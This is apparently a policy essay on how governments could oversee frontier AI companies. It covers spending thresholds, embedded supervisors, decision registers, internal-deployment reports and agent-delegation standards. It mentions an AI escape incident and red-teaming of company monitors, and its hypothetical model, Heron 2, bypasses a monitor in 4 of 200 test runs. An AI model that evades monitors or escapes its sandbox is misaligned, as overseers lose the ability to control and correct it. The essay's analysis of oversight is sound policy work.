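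A spending threshold would also close a gap in the California and New York laws. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion a year on training but sells nothing, because it wants to automate AI research before it launches a product. Without revenue, it is not a "large" developer under either law, so it doesn't have to have a safety framework or send summaries about internal use. It must report critical incidents, but it can't be fined for failing to, because those fines apply only to large developers. A spending threshold would cover this company from its first year.

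A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. California uses a simple version of such a test by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

The harder objection is that a dangerous model could come from a company that spends much less, perhaps by using a stronger model to train its own, as DeepSeek did. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for AI behind the frontier. They mention that a law could cover any company that passes either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. This would bring back some arguments about how to count compute, but only for companies below the spending threshold.

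### Supervisors assigned to one company

Regular reports still let the company choose what to write. Bank regulators deal with this by assigning staff to a single institution for years. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures. The supervisors also meet executives, ask how they reached particular decisions, and demand more documents when an answer seems weak.

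The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Being on site matters less at a bank, where most of the evidence is on computers, and British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. AI companies are more like banks in this respect. A supervisor would need the right to see monitoring logs, test transcripts and incident records, and to question the people who wrote them.

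The case for continuous supervision is strongest for internal deployment, where models keep changing between inspections. A team that follows the company continuously can ask about each change while staff still remember why they made it.

The cost would be modest. A team of 20 at each of five companies would cost $50 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person. That is less than a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic must pay within 12 months under its existing contracts. Regulators could charge the companies for the teams, as New York will to pay for running its new office.

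Finding qualified supervisors would be harder. Anyone able to judge whether a monitoring system works could probably earn far more at the company being supervised, and might hope to work there later. Supervisors can also come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. Bank regulators try to prevent this by moving staff to a different institution every few years, making them wait before working for a bank they supervised, and having one team examine the same question at several banks. These measures would make the shortage of supervisors worse. A researcher who would have to stay out of the industry for three years after leaving government might never take the government job.

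Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors also have accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. AI has no agreed equivalent, so its supervisors would rely more on their own judgement. They could more easily favour a company they like or punish one that has annoyed a politician, and confidentiality would hide both. It would help if supervisors had to give written reasons, companies could appeal quickly, and a second agency reviewed a sample of decisions.

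Companies would also worry about leaks. Supervisors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises and leave without a copy of a model's parameters, but they could still remember a valuable idea.

Powers are also useless if supervisors never use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss regulator FINMA had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had done much of the checking on the regulator's behalf.

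### Writing a decision down before acting on it

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a register of important decisions, with each entry written before anyone acts. It would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. The outcome would be added later. An independent supervisor would read everything. The public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objector, so that a junior employee could object safely. If the decision-maker had overridden a warning, the summary would say so.

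AI agents would have their own entries. Each agent would need a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it.

The register would have to cover how staff classify incidents as well as launches. If it covered only launches, it would have missed the June advice from OpenAI's on-call staff to let ExploitGym continue. An entry for that advice would have required a name and a reason, and someone reading it might have connected it with what another team had seen in May.

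But on-call engineers make many such judgements, often at night. If they had to complete a long form for each one, they would soon give the same innocuous answer every time. The register would be more useful if it covered only decisions to continue after an alarm, widen a model's access or weaken a safeguard.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record "can change nothing" if no consequences follow from it. So they also propose a supervisor inside each company who could stop training runs above a set amount of compute, releases above a set level of capability, and agents working outside a sandbox. The companies would all pay into a fund that covers the supervisor's salary, and the chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it.

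That body does not exist yet. A contract could set up the arrangement quickly, but a company that might lose years of work if ordered to stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect that lasting supervision will need a law. Publishing the register would not need one, and a single company could begin next week. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

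They also want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose Heron took six months to build and two to check, and its successor takes two months to build and three to check. The company would finish building the model after that while reviewers were still checking the successor. It would have to say beforehand which checks it must finish before taking the next step. The two times do not measure safety, because a longer review is not necessarily a better one.

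### Reports on internal models and agents

Charnock and colleagues deal with a more basic problem. California and New York require summaries about internal use but barely specify what should be in them. The researchers drew up a list of questions and chose four that would tell officials a lot at little cost to the company:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
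- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

A company would answer every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. It could give the public a short version and send the details to a regulator. Some of this information is already public. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company.

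Full publication would create three problems. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might do the same. A detailed account of its monitors would help anyone trying to evade them, including a misaligned model. And a company might look less hard for weaknesses if it had to publish every one it found. Confidential reports to the regulator reduce the first two problems but only partly address the third, because the regulator would still see the weaknesses.

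A report is also hard to check from outside. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not know about them, so it could not have reported them in a questionnaire. Regulators could use the written answers to decide where to send outside researchers like Rein.

Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a standard for how companies report the work they hand over to AI agents. Companies now choose which figures to report, such as the share of code that agents write. That share is already above 90% at Anthropic, but it is little help in judging whether anyone is in control.

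Regulators could set a standard that requires companies to report how often their reviewers miss faults that testers have planted. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar at airports, where it adds images of fictitious weapons to live X-ray screens and counts how many its officers notice. The results would probably overstate how well reviewers usually perform, since they may work harder if they suspect a test.

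Companies would also report how long they take to deal with a real problem, in three parts: from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In OpenAI's September escape, the last part took almost 90% of the time. A regulator who saw only the total might have asked for a faster monitor, which would have helped little.

Finally, a company would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run, and report any that an agent made anyway. It would also test whether its managers reject flawed proposals from agents. This part of the standard is the most valuable because a company can prepare the list now, before agents are good enough that it is tempted to hand those decisions over.

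### One decision under each rule

Suppose Heron's maker has finished training Heron 2 but has not released it. On 1 February 2027, the head of research extends access from 50 researchers to all 3,000 employees and lets Heron 2 run as an agent with access to the company's code and messages. Heron 2 had bypassed a monitor in 4 of 200 test runs. A safety researcher objected in writing, but the head of research overruled the objection. The company had sent its most recent quarterly summaries to California and New York on 15 January.

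| Rule or proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A summary of risks from internal use, perhaps without this decision | One office in each state, in confidence | By 15 April |
| Illinois | A similar summary; later, an audit | The state emergency agency; an auditor | At the next regular summary; audits from 2028 |
| European Union | An updated model report, if internal use counts as putting the model on the market | The AI Office | After the change, or otherwise at release |
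| US testing before release | Nothing, unless the company volunteers Heron 2 | CAISI or intelligence agencies | Before release, if at all |
| Company-level regulation | The decision, if it counts as major | The government, the public or both, as the law chooses | Between regular reports |
| Continuous supervision | The plan, the tests and the objection, if supervisors ask | The assigned supervisors | Possibly before 1 February |
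| Decision register | Who decided, and that they overrode a warning | The supervisor in full, the public in summary | Entry written before access widens |
| Internal-deployment reports | New uses, safeguards and human review | A regulator, with a public summary | On a significant change, or within 90 days |
| Standard for AI agents | Whether people must approve such decisions, and how many faults reviewers miss | The government, and perhaps the public | On whatever schedule the standard sets |

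Under the state laws, officials might wait 73 days for a summary, in which the company could truthfully say that it had assessed the risks of internal use and found them acceptable. The company would not have to mention the researcher or the four runs. By April, Heron 2 might have written much of the code for its successor. Still, an executive who expects to sign such a summary may ask for better tests beforehand.

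Under current law, regulators could find out soonest from the researcher. California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The researcher could report on the first day, but would have to decide whether 4 runs in 200 showed such a danger, and could lose their career if a court later disagreed.

An outsider would be involved early enough to change the decision only under continuous supervision, or under the decision register if a supervisor could also stop agents from leaving the sandbox. These two options would also do the most damage if the outsider were wrong. If every change of access had to wait two weeks, the company might lose months of work each year and gain very little safety. A sensible rule would apply the first time a model leaves its sandbox, and again when it gains a power as significant as access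 to the company's code. The supervisor would have a few days to object, after which the company could go ahead.

New York may be able to do part of this without a new law. A large developer cannot develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office" that enforces the Act. The office could ask each company to name the executive who approves wider internal use, and to update the statement when that person changes. New York would then know whom to call about Heron 2 on 1 February, though not what the model had done in testing. However, the statute lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might decide that legislators meant nothing more.
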